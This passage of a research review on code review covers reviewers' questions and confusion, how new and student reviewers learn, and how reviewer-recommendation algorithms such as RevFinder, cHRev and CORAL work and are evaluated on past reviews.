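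The sample probably exaggerates this, because it contained only threads with at least two comments. Authors often fix a clear defect without replying, while a question usually needs an answer, so the sample likely has too many questions and too few defects.

### Seven things reviewers ask about

In *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018) collected 900 discussion threads from OpenStack, Android and Qt that each began with a reviewer's question, and sorted them into seven information needs. The examples in the table paraphrase real questions. The last column shows where the answer can be found, which is an inference from the paper's examples because Pascarella and colleagues did not classify the needs this way.

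| What the reviewer needs to know | Example | Frequency | Likely source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Suitability of an alternative solution*: would another approach work? | Could this code move out of the loop? | Most common by far | The codebase, plus the author if there was a reason to avoid it |
| *Correct understanding*: has the reviewer read the change correctly? | Is this heading empty now, or does it tell readers that these are C++ classes? | Second | The change, if it is clear; otherwise the author |
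| *Rationale*: why make this change, or make it this way? | Why did you replace this code, and where was it failing? | Third | The author, unless a description or bug report explains it |
| *Code context*: how does the surrounding code behave? | When would this condition be false but not undefined? | Less common | The codebase |
| *Necessity*: does the project need this part? | Is this needed? | Less common | The codebase |
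| *Specialised expertise*: who can solve a problem that the reviewer can't? | Do either of you have an idea how to fix this before the release? | Less common | Another person |
| *Splittable*: should this be more than one change? | This looks unrelated. Should it be separate? | Rarest | The change |

File familiarity should help most with code context and necessity. When the reviewer in the table asked about the condition, the author replied with a file name and a line number. The reviewer already had access to that file, but would have had to know where to look. Familiarity should help less with rationale, because even someone who wrote most of a file may not know why a colleague wants to change it. The author's description doesn't always help either, and one interviewee had seen descriptions that had nothing in common with the code.

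Questions about reviewers' most common need don't reliably show a lack of knowledge. A reviewer who asks whether some code could move out of a loop usually thinks it could and is politely suggesting the change. Code authors often made the suggested change without replying. People who know a file well might ask more of these questions than newcomers would, so the number of questions in a review is a poor measure of how well the reviewer knows the code. The use of questions as suggestions also helps explain why code authors in different studies disagreed about whether questions are useful.

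Reviewers typically waited about five hours for a first reply, or seven if they had asked about an alternative or about necessity. About 18% of the threads never got a reply. Questions to specialists were answered fastest, in a median of one hour, but the differences between the needs were not statistically significant.

Pascarella and colleagues discussed their results with four developers from the three projects and a focus group of three people at a software quality firm. The focus group doubted that questions about correct understanding were as common as the researchers had found. At their firm, a reviewer who doesn't understand something walks over to the author's desk. Reviewers at Microsoft also did this in 20% to 40% of cases. Written discussions in companies may therefore leave out many of the questions asked by reviewers unfamiliar with the code.

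### What confuses reviewers

Reviewers can also be confused without asking a question. *Confusion Detection in Code Reviews* (Ebert, Castor and colleagues, 2017) searched Android's review comments for hedging words such as "maybe" and "sort of", and four people then read 800 of the matching comments. They had to ignore hedges that were only polite, as in "maybe add tests". Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for comments on a whole change and 0.49 for comments on particular lines. After discussing their disagreements, they judged that 18% of the comments on whole changes and 21% of those on particular lines expressed confusion. Confusion is probably less common among all Android comments, since most comments on whole changes contained no sign of doubt.

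In *Confusion in Code Reviews*, Ebert, Castor and colleagues (2019) looked for the causes of confusion in 307 confused comments from Android and 54 survey responses. They found 507 statements about causes and sorted them into 30 reasons. The most common reason was a missing rationale, with 66 statements. Doubts about non-functional qualities of the solution, such as speed or readability, were second, with 49. One reviewer, for example, had measured transfer speeds with and without a change and couldn't see any difference. Unfamiliarity with the existing code had 47 statements, and a lack of programming skills had 40.

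About 41% of respondents said they were confused in at least half of the reviews they did, while 12% said the same about reviews of their own code. These figures are rough, because the researchers emailed 4,645 Android developers and got only 17 valid responses, then recruited the rest through social media. People who are often confused may be more likely to answer a survey about confusion. Experienced reviewers did not report significantly less confusion, but with so few respondents, only a large difference would have been statistically significant.

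The order of the reasons changed when the researchers asked developers directly how often each one confused them. For *An Exploratory Study on Confusion in Code Reviews* (Ebert, Castor and colleagues, 2021), 62 developers rated 28 reasons on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (more than once a day). Long or complex changes came first with an average of 2.40, where 2 means once a month, and unfamiliar code averaged 2.11.

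A lack of programming skills fell from fourth place to second from last. Ebert and colleagues suspect that developers don't like to admit their own shortcomings, and it is easier to say that a change was too long. If they are right, unfamiliarity may also be the problem more often than respondents reported.

### Approving without understanding

In the 2019 study, the most commonly reported consequence of confusion was a delayed decision on the change, which accounted for 31 of the 98 statements about consequences. Eleven statements were about worse reviews, another eleven about longer discussions, and eight about blind approval, in which a reviewer accepts a change without understanding it. One respondent described blind approval as hoping "your coworker knows what they're doing" and said it was how serious bugs reach users. A few reviewers instead rejected confusing changes. One said that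 confusion sometimes led to a better solution.

Reviewers usually coped with confusion by looking for more information. Of 116 statements about coping, 36 were about asking for information in the review tool, 28 about studying the existing code or its documentation, and 12 about talking to colleagues elsewhere. Five were about testing the change, and only one listed blind approval.

These numbers don't show how common blind approval is, since they count statements, not reviews. Blind approval would be hard to measure any other way, because a reviewer who gives up and approves leaves the same record as one who checked everything and found no problems. All the evidence on consequences and coping came from the survey, not the 307 comments.

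### What Mozilla's developers call a good review

Kononenko, Baysal and Godfrey (2016) surveyed 88 of Mozilla's core developers for *Code Review Quality*. They report that developers associate a good review mainly with thorough feedback, a reviewer familiar with the code, and the quality of the code itself. An earlier technical report, *A Qualitative Exploratory Study of How OSS Developers Define Code Review Quality* (Kononenko and Baysal, 2015), gives the counts.

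Of the 86 people who described a well-done review, 33 mentioned thorough feedback and 26 mentioned understanding the change or the codebase. Human factors came up in 24 answers and timeliness in 17. Only seven people mentioned catching bugs, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to write down.

The survey also asked people for their biggest challenge in reviewing. The most common answer was understanding the codebase or its subject area (21 of 55 people), followed by lack of time (14). Eight people said it was understanding the reasons for a change.

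The researchers invited only developers who had been contributing to Mozilla for about a year and a half or longer and had written or reviewed at least 15 changes in the past year. About three quarters had worked in software development for at least seven years. So in a codebase as large as Mozilla's, even developers with considerable project experience can have trouble understanding what they review. The answers don't show how much of that trouble comes from unfamiliar files, because the category also includes knowledge of the subject area.

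In *Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (2019), a later Microsoft study, surveyed developers who submitted changes said their top challenge was getting feedback in time. Some of the delay may come from reviewers trying to understand the code, but a long review queue would also delay feedback.

### How missing context could weaken a review

These accounts suggest how unfamiliarity could make a review worse. Suppose Ana changes the library's loan system so that renewing a book no longer cancels a fine. Carla, who has never seen this code, has half an hour to review it. She asks why the change is necessary and where the system calculates fines. Ana answers both questions five hours later, when Carla is busy with something else. Carla now knows enough to start checking whether the change is correct, but she approves it without checking because Ana sounds confident.

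Ben wrote the code for fines. He spends his half hour on the change itself and remembers that a nightly job also cancels fines on renewed books, so Ana has fixed only half of the problem. Carla might have found this too, but she used up her time and comments on working out what Ben already knew.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Bacchelli and Bird saw that reviewers who started from the description were slower to comment and asked for reasons, and respondents to the confusion survey admitted to approving changes blindly. But neither study followed individual reviewers from a first question to a missed defect. Outsiders may also leave shallow comments because nobody expects them to check the whole change. For example, some Microsoft developers added a team mailing list as an optional reviewer just to keep everyone informed.

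If lost time is the main problem, a generalist reviewer who gets quick answers should do almost as well as someone who knows the file, as long as the generalist knows what to ask. Ebert and colleagues cite Armour's distinction between lacking knowledge and being unaware that you lack it. In the earlier example of reminder emails, a reviewer who assumes that all branches store dates in the same time zone isn't confused and has no reason to ask. Surveys and discussions can't reveal this kind of ignorance, which may be the most dangerous. It can also affect people who know the file if they skip the description and assume that the code still works the way they remember.

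### Tools that supply context

Researchers have proposed many tools to help reviewers understand changes, but most deal with long or complex changes. Ebert and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2019 for work on the five most frequent reasons for confusion and found 38 articles. Of these, 31 discussed long or complex changes and only three discussed missing rationale. A program can measure size much more easily than it can detect missing rationale. Splitting a change can make it easier to read, but the reviewer may still not know what the change is for. Davila and Nunes, who also covered research up to 2019, found that most evaluations of review tools did not involve people.

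Pascarella and colleagues describe Diggit, a tool that did reach developers. It uses a project's history to warn about edits that may be missing from a change and about files that are growing too large or complex. A colleague who knows a file might give the same warnings from memory. When Chatley and Jones, who built Diggit, tried it at a company, developers fixed 51% of the problems it raised. Many of the warnings were therefore worth acting on, but the result doesn't show whether reviewers understood the changes any better.

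Gherald and CG-Diff, the two tools described with the experiments, give reviewers context directly. Gherald, whose users found more of the known defects, shows reviewers where to be careful. CG-Diff shows function calls, which mainly helps with questions about code context. Neither tool can show why the author wanted the change.

Few of Mozilla's developers asked for help of this kind. Of the 51 who named tools they wanted, 15 asked for automatic style checks, 12 for better development environments and 11 for better displays of what had changed. Only six asked for a way to navigate the code within the review tool, even though understanding the codebase was the most common challenge. This was in 2015, and they may not have expected software to help much with understanding.

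A language model that can read the whole codebase could probably answer many questions about context and necessity in seconds instead of hours. Questions about rationale are harder because, if nobody wrote down the reason for a change, a model can only suggest a plausible one. A reviewer who accepts a wrong explanation will stop asking. Such a tool could therefore reduce questions in reviews while letting more defects through, so a test of it should count missed defects as well as time saved. Reviewers can ask the author instead, though the author of an agent-written change may not know the reason for every line either.

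Reviewers sometimes need to ask another colleague a question, so Pascarella and colleagues suggest software that helps a reviewer find an expert on one part of a change. The recommenders they knew of were meant to help authors find reviewers for whole changes or files. With the proposed software, a generalist could review most of a change alone and consult someone who knows the file only on the parts that require it.

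## New and novice reviewers: what they contribute and how they learn

A reviewer who has never seen a file may know it well in a year. Until then, how useful their comments are depends on what is new to them. Suppose Carla has just started reviewing changes to the library's loan system. She may have 15 years of experience at another company and only have to learn this one's code and habits. She may have moved from the team that runs the library's catalogue, so she knows the organisation but not the project. Or she may have just graduated and never reviewed code outside a course. Researchers often call reviewers in all three situations inexperienced, but findings about graduates may not apply to a veteran who has changed jobs.

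### The first year at Microsoft

In the largest study of people new to a company, Bosu and colleagues compared the usefulness density of comments (the proportion that were useful) at Microsoft by how long the reviewer had worked there. It was lowest in the first three months, rose most during the first three quarters and stayed fairly stable after the first year.

| Product | New employees | After the first year |
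|---|---|---|
| Azure | 60% | 66% |
| Bing | 62% | 67% |
| Visual Studio | 60% | 70% |
| Office | 60% | 68% |
| Exchange | 60% to 65% | No steady trend |

Bosu and colleagues attribute the rise to "ramp up" time, when new employees learn the review process, the project's design and the company's coding practices. After that, they say, new employees can be as useful as their senior colleagues. In the four products with a clear trend, new employees wrote only about one more unhelpful comment per 10 to 20 comments than employees who had been there for a year.

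The curve may rise partly because some people who wrote poor comments left, so it doesn't prove that individual reviewers improved. But departures would have to be very common to explain the whole rise. Suppose the people who stayed at Office always had a density of 68%, and those who left had 40%. To bring the starting average down to 60%, the leavers would have to write almost 30% of all new employees' comments.

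A more plausible alternative is that the mix of files people review changes. New employees review many files for the first time, and only about 35% of comments on first reviews of a file were useful, half the share for later reviews. If the share of comments on first-time files fell from 29% to 6% over the year, the average would rise from 60% to 68% without anyone becoming a better reviewer in general. Comparing new and long-serving employees who had reviewed a file equally often would test this, but Bosu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

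An employee who moves to a team with a new codebase keeps most of the benefit of the first year if that year mostly taught general reviewing skill and company practices, but has to start again if it mostly built familiarity with particular files. The curve is also weak evidence about graduates, because the measure of tenure counts a developer with 20 years of experience elsewhere as new.

### First-time reviewers in open source

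There is less evidence on people who are new to an open-source project. The closest comparison is in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, where newcomers explained their comments less often than experienced reviewers did. Time alone doesn't seem to bring newcomers up to the level of experienced reviewers, since Nova's casual contributors wrote less useful comments despite their long tenures.

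*Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors*, a briefing on 18 studies, describes research on more than 100,000 reviews from six open-source communities, including Apache and the Linux kernel. In that research, expertise in the relevant subsystem was a good indicator of review quality. This suggests that a newcomer could become useful in one part of a large project before learning the rest, although the finding is about expertise in general, not people's first reviews.

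Researchers know more about newcomers as authors than as reviewers. In *Code review for newcomers*, Kovalenko and Bacchelli (2018) studied 60 projects from Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, and defined newcomers as people making their first, second or third contribution to a project. Projects merged 70% of newcomers' changes in Eclipse and OpenStack and 79% in Qt, compared with 85% to 90% of other people's changes.

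These figures are weak evidence of how well newcomers review, and bias may also distort them as a measure of how well newcomers write code. In an experiment described in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its author was labelled junior. This penalty did not differ significantly between senior and junior reviewers.

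Kovalenko and Bacchelli's data are more informative about what newcomers can learn from the reviews they receive. In 13 of the 20 OpenStack projects, newcomers' changes went to less experienced reviewers than other changes did, and in 14 they received fewer comments. Eclipse showed mostly no difference, and Qt was mixed. Kovalenko and Bacchelli point out that OpenStack's newcomers may have submitted easier changes. But if newcomers learn to review partly by reading good comments on their own code, many of OpenStack's newcomers had fewer examples to learn from.

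### What reviewers need to learn

In *Competencies for Code Review*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Calikli and colleagues (2023) worked with experts to identify 27 competencies relevant to reviewing. They then asked 105 reviewers how often they used each one, how important it was, how good they were at it and how much they wanted to improve. The reviewers considered technical competencies, clear communication and constructive feedback essential. They generally felt confident about the technical competencies but less confident about the other two.

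Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues therefore recommend that training pay more attention to communication. That seems sensible for experienced developers, but self-ratings can't show which skills people lack. Reviewers usually find out when an author misunderstands a comment, but they may never learn about a defect they missed, so they could easily overrate their technical skill.

Teams could also teach reading strategies. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) found that reviewers first decide how much of a change to cover and in what order. They then split it into manageable chunks or choose what to read by difficulty, and often leave the review tool to look at other code or test the change. Some form expectations about the change before reading it, or talk to its author first. A novice who reads every file from top to bottom may not know that experienced colleagues do any of this.

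A shadow review is one way to pass on such habits. Carla reviews a change that Ben is also reviewing, writes her comments before seeing his, and then compares the two sets with him. Her approval doesn't count, so Ana doesn't rely on her to catch faults. Carla and Ben could also read the change together while he explains what he is checking and why. The Microsoft teams that had new developers review code before editing it used a simpler form of apprenticeship.

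Few studies have measured the results of such workplace training. Most research on teaching code review has used students, who are easier to assign to groups and whose work is easier to grade. Even these studies have often relied on opinions. Koitz-Hristov, for example, compared individual, pair and team reviews in a first-year algorithms course, but judged them by students' perceptions of what they had learned.

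### What helps students find faults

Teachers often give novice reviewers a checklist of what to look for. *Assessing the Students' Understanding and their Mistakes in Code Review Checklists* (2021) describes checklist-based review as more systematic than reviewing without instructions and better suited to inexperienced students. Strickroth (2026) tested checklists in a first-semester Java course in Munich, in *Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists*.

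In each round, Strickroth randomly assigned students to review a classmate's program with a checklist, automatic test results, a model solution or no support. The analysis covers 622 reviews by 168 students. Of these, 566 were of tasks with automatic tests of functional correctness, which let Strickroth check whether the student had judged the program correctly. The times in the table cover all 622.

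| Support | Correct programs recognised | Faulty programs recognised | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 33% | 2 min 49 s |
| Test results | 98% | 38% | 3 min 51 s |
| Model solution | 89% | 30% | 4 min 29 s |
| Checklist | 89% | 45% | 4 min 46 s |

Students gave most of the faulty programs top marks for correctness. They judged 60% of the programs correctly, but 56% of the programs were faulty, so calling every program faulty would have been almost as accurate. Their median confidence rating was still 4 out of 4 with every kind of support.

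The checklist group recognised the most faulty programs, but the differences in accuracy between the four groups were not statistically significant. Students spent significantly longer on their reviews with a checklist or a model solution than without support. They liked model solutions best, although the group that had them recognised the fewest faulty programs. Strickroth suggests that a model solution may draw attention to a program's overall structure and away from specific errors.

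Students often missed faults despite clear evidence of them. On the one task where some students could see functional test results, they failed to recognise 60% of the faulty programs. They may have struggled to interpret the results, or decided that the program was good enough. In the 35 reviews where students downloaded the files, which let them run the code, they recognised 71% of the faulty programs, compared with 32% in the other reviews. More diligent students may have been more likely to download the files, but it would be easy to require everyone to run the code and see whether the result holds.

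Practice doesn't reliably fix these problems. Strickroth cites several studies in which students' reviewing or programming skills improved over time and one that found no improvement in reviewing. There is evidence that students learn more from giving feedback than from receiving it, particularly when they write detailed explanations, but the median review in the Munich course was only 20 words long.

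In *A Serious Game Approach to Introduce the Code Review Practice*, Ardic and Tuzun (2024) tried to make practice more engaging with a game. Players find and classify planted defects in code and get explanations of the answers. In a later version, they can also take the author's role and respond to a reviewer's comments. Across three case studies with 280 students, the average quiz score rose from 61 to 70 out of 100 after playing, and students reported more confidence.

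Some of that gain may come from taking the same 24-question quiz twice, since no comparison group took it without playing. The quiz covered terms and procedures as well as short pieces of code, so it can show that students learned what code review involves, but not that they would find more faults in a colleague's change a month later.

### Learning to review when AI writes the code

Beginners now have less reason to read code carefully, because AI models solve most introductory exercises correctly. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, addressed this by deliberately adding bugs to correct AI-generated code. Students in an introductory course described a program in ordinary language, and a model wrote it. If the code passed hidden tests, the system had the model write five faulty variants and showed the student the first one that ran but failed the tests.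 In one sorting exercise, the bug was a loop that started at the wrong position.

The researchers analysed 2,636 sessions by 917 students. After a planted bug, students more often edited the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed than after an ordinary failure. When their own instructions caused the failure, they more often rewrote the instructions. This is partly to be expected, because a planted bug is designed to leave the program close to correct.

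Students described the exercise as useful practice in reviewing and debugging. But they knew the model was likely to make mistakes, and they could run tests that showed a failure. A reviewer at work often sees code that has passed its tests and must decide whether anything is wrong. Giving students a mix of correct and faulty programs without test results would be closer to that task, and would also show how many false alarms they raise.

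AI can also write the comments. *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (Oliveira, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes adding an AI reviewer to team projects in a master's course in Melbourne. The reviewer was given a checklist and pointed out problems without supplying finished code, so that students had to work out the corrections themselves. Students made at least one further commit after 32% of the successful AI reviews in 2023 and 33% in 2024. Any later commit counted, even one unrelated to the comments, so students may have acted on a smaller share of the reviews.

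In a survey that 16 of the students answered, 80% agreed that the tool had improved their coding skills and better prepared them for future reviews. However, they had mainly practised responding to comments, and the study didn't test whether they could write good ones. Sun and colleagues found that the least experienced developers on GitHub acted on AI comments five times as often as the most experienced. Their code may have contained more of the simple faults that AI tools could find, or they may have been less able to recognise bad advice.

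AI seems to be weakening code review as a way of teaching at work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Of the 322 who answered questions about how review had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. Half said review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. One interviewee felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs", because authors gave the review comments to their coding agents.

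The survey recorded reviewers' impressions and didn't measure what junior developers had learned. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase, and 38% disagreed. A novice who reads changes carefully can learn from them even if the author doesn't.

Of the same respondents, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and interviewees credited AI with clearing up many smaller problems. New reviewers can comment on naming, layout and obvious errors from their first day. If AI tools deal with these first, novices have to start with questions that require much more knowledge of the system.

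*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could get worse over time. In its theory, large amounts of AI-written code lead to shallower reviews, which give developers less practice and less understanding of the codebase, so their later reviews are worse. Agarwal and colleagues built the theory from blog posts and Reddit discussions and present it as a set of claims to test. The first part of the theory fits what developers told Newman and colleagues, but nobody has yet shown that reviewers' skills are declining as a result.

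### Whether novices should review real changes

The simplest argument for including novices is that people become familiar with files partly by reviewing them. At Microsoft, reviewers' comments became more useful over roughly their first five reviews of a file, and newcomers who are excluded from reviewing don't get that experience. Excluding them would also leave all the reviews to the same few experts, and the team would lose its knowledge of the code if those experts left.

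The objection is that this training takes up authors' time. Suppose Ana spends five minutes on each unhelpful comment. By the Office figures, 20 comments from a new employee would include eight unhelpful ones, compared with six or seven from someone who had been there for a year. That difference would take Ana about eight extra minutes. If the reviewer has never seen the file, 13 of the 20 comments might be unhelpful, compared with six from someone who has reviewed it before, which would take her 35 extra minutes. Part of that time goes into answering questions, which is how the reviewer learns, but it still leaves Ana less time for her own work.

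If Carla is the only reviewer and approves a change she doesn't understand, a missed defect could be a much bigger problem than the time she took from Ana. Bosu and colleagues therefore recommend that authors invite novices but also include at least one or two experienced reviewers. They didn't test this arrangement, but their data suggest that "experienced" should mean familiar with the file. Someone who has reviewed it about five times may be a better choice than a senior colleague who has never opened it.

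The compromise protects the change only if Ben, the experienced reviewer, reads it carefully. Carla also has to do her own review to learn from it, and having her comment first would help with that. The compromise doesn't shorten Ben's queue, at least until Carla can review alone. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 56% of respondents said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. A team under that pressure may be tempted to save time by dropping the newcomer from the review, and then have nobody to share the work with a year later.

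## Reviewer recommendation: the algorithms and their tests on past reviews

Ana can pair a newcomer with an experienced reviewer only if she knows who the experienced reviewers are, and in a large project she may not. In *Who Should Review My Code?*, Thongtanunam, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2015) read the discussions of 1,461 changes in four open-source projects. They found discussions about who should do the review in 4% of changes at LibreOffice, 5% at OpenStack, 10% at Android and 30% at Qt. Changes with such discussions typically took between 6 and 18 days to reach a decision, depending on the project, while the others took less than a day. The average difference was about 12 days.

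The search for a reviewer may not explain the whole delay. People also ask who should review a change because it has already been waiting, and the LibreOffice figure is based on only about 15 changes. Still, authors clearly do have trouble finding reviewers, and reviewer recommenders are meant to help. These programs score every candidate for a new change, using a formula that is in effect a guess about which kind of expertise matters, and list the highest scorers.

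### From lines of code to graphs

ReviewBot, which Balachandran described in 2013 and built for the software company VMware, relies on the narrowest kind of file familiarity. It finds the earlier reviews that touched the same lines as the new change, and favours people who took part in many of them, especially recently:

line score = number of earlier reviews of the changed lines that the person took part in

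In the four open-source projects, 70% to 90% of lines had changed only once, so ReviewBot often had too little line history to find enough reviewers to recommend.

Thongtanunam and colleagues therefore built RevFinder, which assumes that files stored near each other do related work. It splits each file's path at the slashes and compares the parts:

path similarity = matching parts ÷ parts in the longer path

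RevFinder counts the matching parts in four ways. The *common prefix* is the run of matching parts at the start of both paths, and the *common suffix* is the run at the end. The *common substring* is the longest matching run anywhere. The *common subsequence* is the largest set of parts that appear in the same order in both paths, even if other parts come between them.

Suppose Ana changes `loans/email/reminders.py`, and the project has only two past reviews. Ben reviewed a change to `loans/email/overdue/reminders.py`, and Carla reviewed a change to `loans/sms/reminders.py`.

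| Comparison | Ben's score | Carla's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 | Ben |
| Suffix | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/3 = 0.33 | Carla |
| Substring | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 | Ben |
| Subsequence | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/3 = 0.67 | Ben |

RevFinder combines the four rankings with a Borda count, a voting method in which each ranking gives a candidate points equal to the number of candidates minus the candidate's rank. With two candidates, first place earns one point and second place none. Ben gets three points and Carla gets one, so RevFinder suggests Ben.

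For changes with several files, RevFinder averages the similarity over every pairing of a new file with an old one. It adds up the similarities for all of a person's past reviews, which gives frequent reviewers a large advantage. If Carla had reviewed the text-message file once more, her scores would double and she would come first in all four lists, even though Ben has seen the more closely related code.

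cHRev, by Zanjani, Kagdi and Bird, goes back to the file itself but considers how much each person said about it and how recently. Hajari and colleagues give its formula for one person and one file:

score = *c*/*C* + *w*/*W* + 1/(*d* + 1)

Here *c* is the number of review comments the person has made on the file, and *C* is the number made by everyone. The person commented on the file on *w* of the *W* working days when anyone did, and *d* is the number of days between the person's last comment and the latest one by anyone. cHRev adds up the scores for all the files in the change.

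Suppose a file received ten comments on four different days. Ben wrote nine of them, on three of those days, and Carla wrote the tenth nine days after his last. Ben scores 0.9 + 0.75 + 0.1 = 1.75, and Carla scores 0.1 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.35. Carla gets most of her score for having commented last. If she had commented one day after Ben's last comment, his recency score would have been 0.5 instead of 0.1.

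A recommender can also look for knowledge of tools. Rahman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *CORRECT*, describe a browser extension for developers at the company Vendasta. It lists the external libraries and specialised technologies in the changed files, then does the same for the project's 30 most recent closed pull requests. It compares the lists by cosine similarity, which takes this form if each item counts once:

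similarity = shared items ÷ √(items in the new change × items in the old one)

If the new change uses four items and an old one uses nine, three of them shared, the similarity is 3/√36, or 0.5. The extension adds this to the score of everyone who reviewed the old change, then suggests five people. Someone can rank high without having opened the changed files, so this comes closer than the other formulas to a search for a capable generalist reviewer. But the candidates all come from those 30 pull requests, so a colleague who knows the library well but hasn't reviewed in the project lately will not appear.

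Microsoft's CORAL (unrelated to the comment generator CoRAL) recommends reviewers using a graph of records from 332 code repositories. Zhang, Bird and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Using Large-scale Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Code Review Recommendations at Microsoft*. The graph has about 5.9 million nodes and 23.8 million links. The nodes include people, files, pull requests, work items and the words in their titles and descriptions. A link might record that a person reviewed a pull request or that a pull request changed a file.

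CORAL represents each node as a vector, a list of numbers, which a neural network updates from the vectors of the node's neighbours. For a node *u*, the update is:

new vector of *u* = σ(Σ *W*ᵣ × vector of *v* ÷ √(*n*ᵤ × *n*ᵥ) + *W*₀ × vector of *u*)

The sum runs over every neighbour *v* and every type of link *r*. *n*ᵤ and *n*ᵥ are the numbers of neighbours that *u* and *v* have through that type of link, so a file that everybody edits has less influence on each person. The network learns the weights *W*ᵣ and *W*₀, and σ is a fixed function that lets it represent more than simple sums. After two rounds of updates, a person's vector can reflect things two links away, such as the words in pull requests they reviewed.

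Training adjusts the network's weights so that linked nodes have vectors with a large dot product (the sum of the products of matching numbers) and unlinked nodes have vectors with a small one. For a new pull request, CORAL computes a vector from its files, words and author and suggests the people whose vectors have the largest dot products with it. If Carla has reviewed many changes described with the words "reminder" and "overdue", she can rank high for Ana's change even if those changes were all in another repository.

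### Scores on past reviews

Researchers usually test such programs by backtest and report one or both of two measures. *Top-k accuracy* is the share of changes for which at least one of the actual reviewers is among the first *k* names. *Mean reciprocal rank*, or MRR, also gives credit for placing the person high on the list:

MRR = average of (1 ÷ rank of the first actual reviewer in the list)

A change counts as 0 if the list contains no actual reviewer. Suppose a program ranks the actual reviewer first for one change, fourth for another, and not at all for a third. Its top-3 accuracy is 1/3 and its MRR is (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3, or 0.42. A program can get an MRR of 0.5 by always ranking the actual reviewer second, or by ranking them first for half the changes and leaving them off the list for the rest.

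Thongtanunam and colleagues ran RevFinder and their own version of ReviewBot on 42,045 reviews, using only earlier reviews to make each recommendation.

| Project | RevFinder, top 1 | RevFinder, top 10 | RevFinder, MRR | ReviewBot, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 46% | 86% | 0.60 | 29% |
| OpenStack | 38% | 87% | 0.55 | 41% |
| Qt | 20% | 69% | 0.31 | 28% |
| LibreOffice | 24% | 74% | 0.40 | 10% |

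RevFinder's best-known result, a top-10 accuracy of 79%, is the unweighted average of the four projects. More than half of the reviews came from Qt, where RevFinder did worst, so its accuracy over all the reviews was about 75%. It did just as well on the changes in the first sample whose authors had trouble finding a reviewer, averaging 80%.

Ten names is a long list for someone who needs one reviewer, and RevFinder's first suggestion was wrong more than half the time in every project. ReviewBot is also a weak baseline for code with so little line history. A harder test would compare RevFinder with a fixed list of the ten busiest reviewers. LibreOffice had only 63 reviewers in the data, and in projects where a fifth of the reviewers do most of the reviews, such a list might include an actual reviewer for a large share of past changes.

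Scores also depend heavily on the project. In *A Large-Scale Study on Source Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Lipčák and Rossi (2018) report that ReviewBot's first five names had included an actual reviewer for 81% and 92% of changes in two company projects. They tested RevFinder on 51 projects with about 293,000 pull requests. Its top-10 accuracy was 87% overall but 79% on the 14 projects that used Gerrit. A statistical method that also considered who had written the change had a similar average MRR but beat RevFinder by more than 20 points in three projects. Lipčák and Rossi suspect that automated accounts, which they couldn't remove from the Gerrit data, made some reviewers easier to predict.

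The same recommender can therefore look good or mediocre depending on the data. cHRev's inventors reported an average MRR of 0.67 on four projects, and Hajari and colleagues got 0.51 on five others. CORAL ranked an invited reviewer first for 50% of pull requests and in its top three for 73%, but these figures don't show whether it would beat cHRev on the same changes.

### Past reviewers as the answer key

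All these tests treat a change's actual reviewer as the right answer, even if someone else would have reviewed it better. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), from Meta, points out that much of the research makes this assumption. Zhang and colleagues remark that nobody would need a recommender if past choices of reviewer had always been correct.

An algorithm can score highly by identifying expertise well or by accurately copying how authors choose reviewers. Doğan and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the validity of ground truth in code reviewer recommendation studies*, compared how developers choose reviewers with the assumptions behind the algorithms. From an informal literature review and data from earlier studies, they concluded that the assigned reviewer may not be the ideal one, which makes past assignments an unreliable standard for testing the algorithms.

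Deployed recommenders make this worse by changing the review record. If a program suggests Ben for every change to the reminder files and Ana accepts because his name is at the top, Ben will appear in next year's data as the usual reviewer. A new version of the program can then score well by naming him again. Microsoft has this problem because an earlier recommender there added reviewers directly to pull requests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many of the reviewers counted as correct in CORAL's test came from that program. They also split the pull requests at random instead of by date, so CORAL could learn from reviews done after the ones it had to predict.

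A program that perfectly predicted past reviewer assignments would also reproduce any unfair imbalance in them. *A First Look at Fairness of Machine Learning Based Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) found that male reviewers received on average 7.25% more recommendations than expected from their share of the reviewers.

One response is to remove suspect reviewers from the ground truth, the past reviewer assignments treated as correct answers. In *Detection and Elimination of Systematic Labeling Bias in Code Reviewer Recommendation Systems*, Tecimer, Tüzün and colleagues (2021) removed reviewers who had approved a bug fix that didn't last. On data from two open-source projects, this raised the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of five recommenders by up to 26%. A follow-up, *Cleaning ground truth data in software task assignment*, reports an average gain of 18% for three recommenders that learn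 from data.

This filter uses the outcome of the review, which ordinary backtests ignore. But a failed fix doesn't prove that the reviewer was a poor choice, since the bug may have been unusually hard. If experts get the hardest bugs, the filter could remove some of the best reviewers. A higher MRR still means only that the programs' recommendations better match the remaining assignments.

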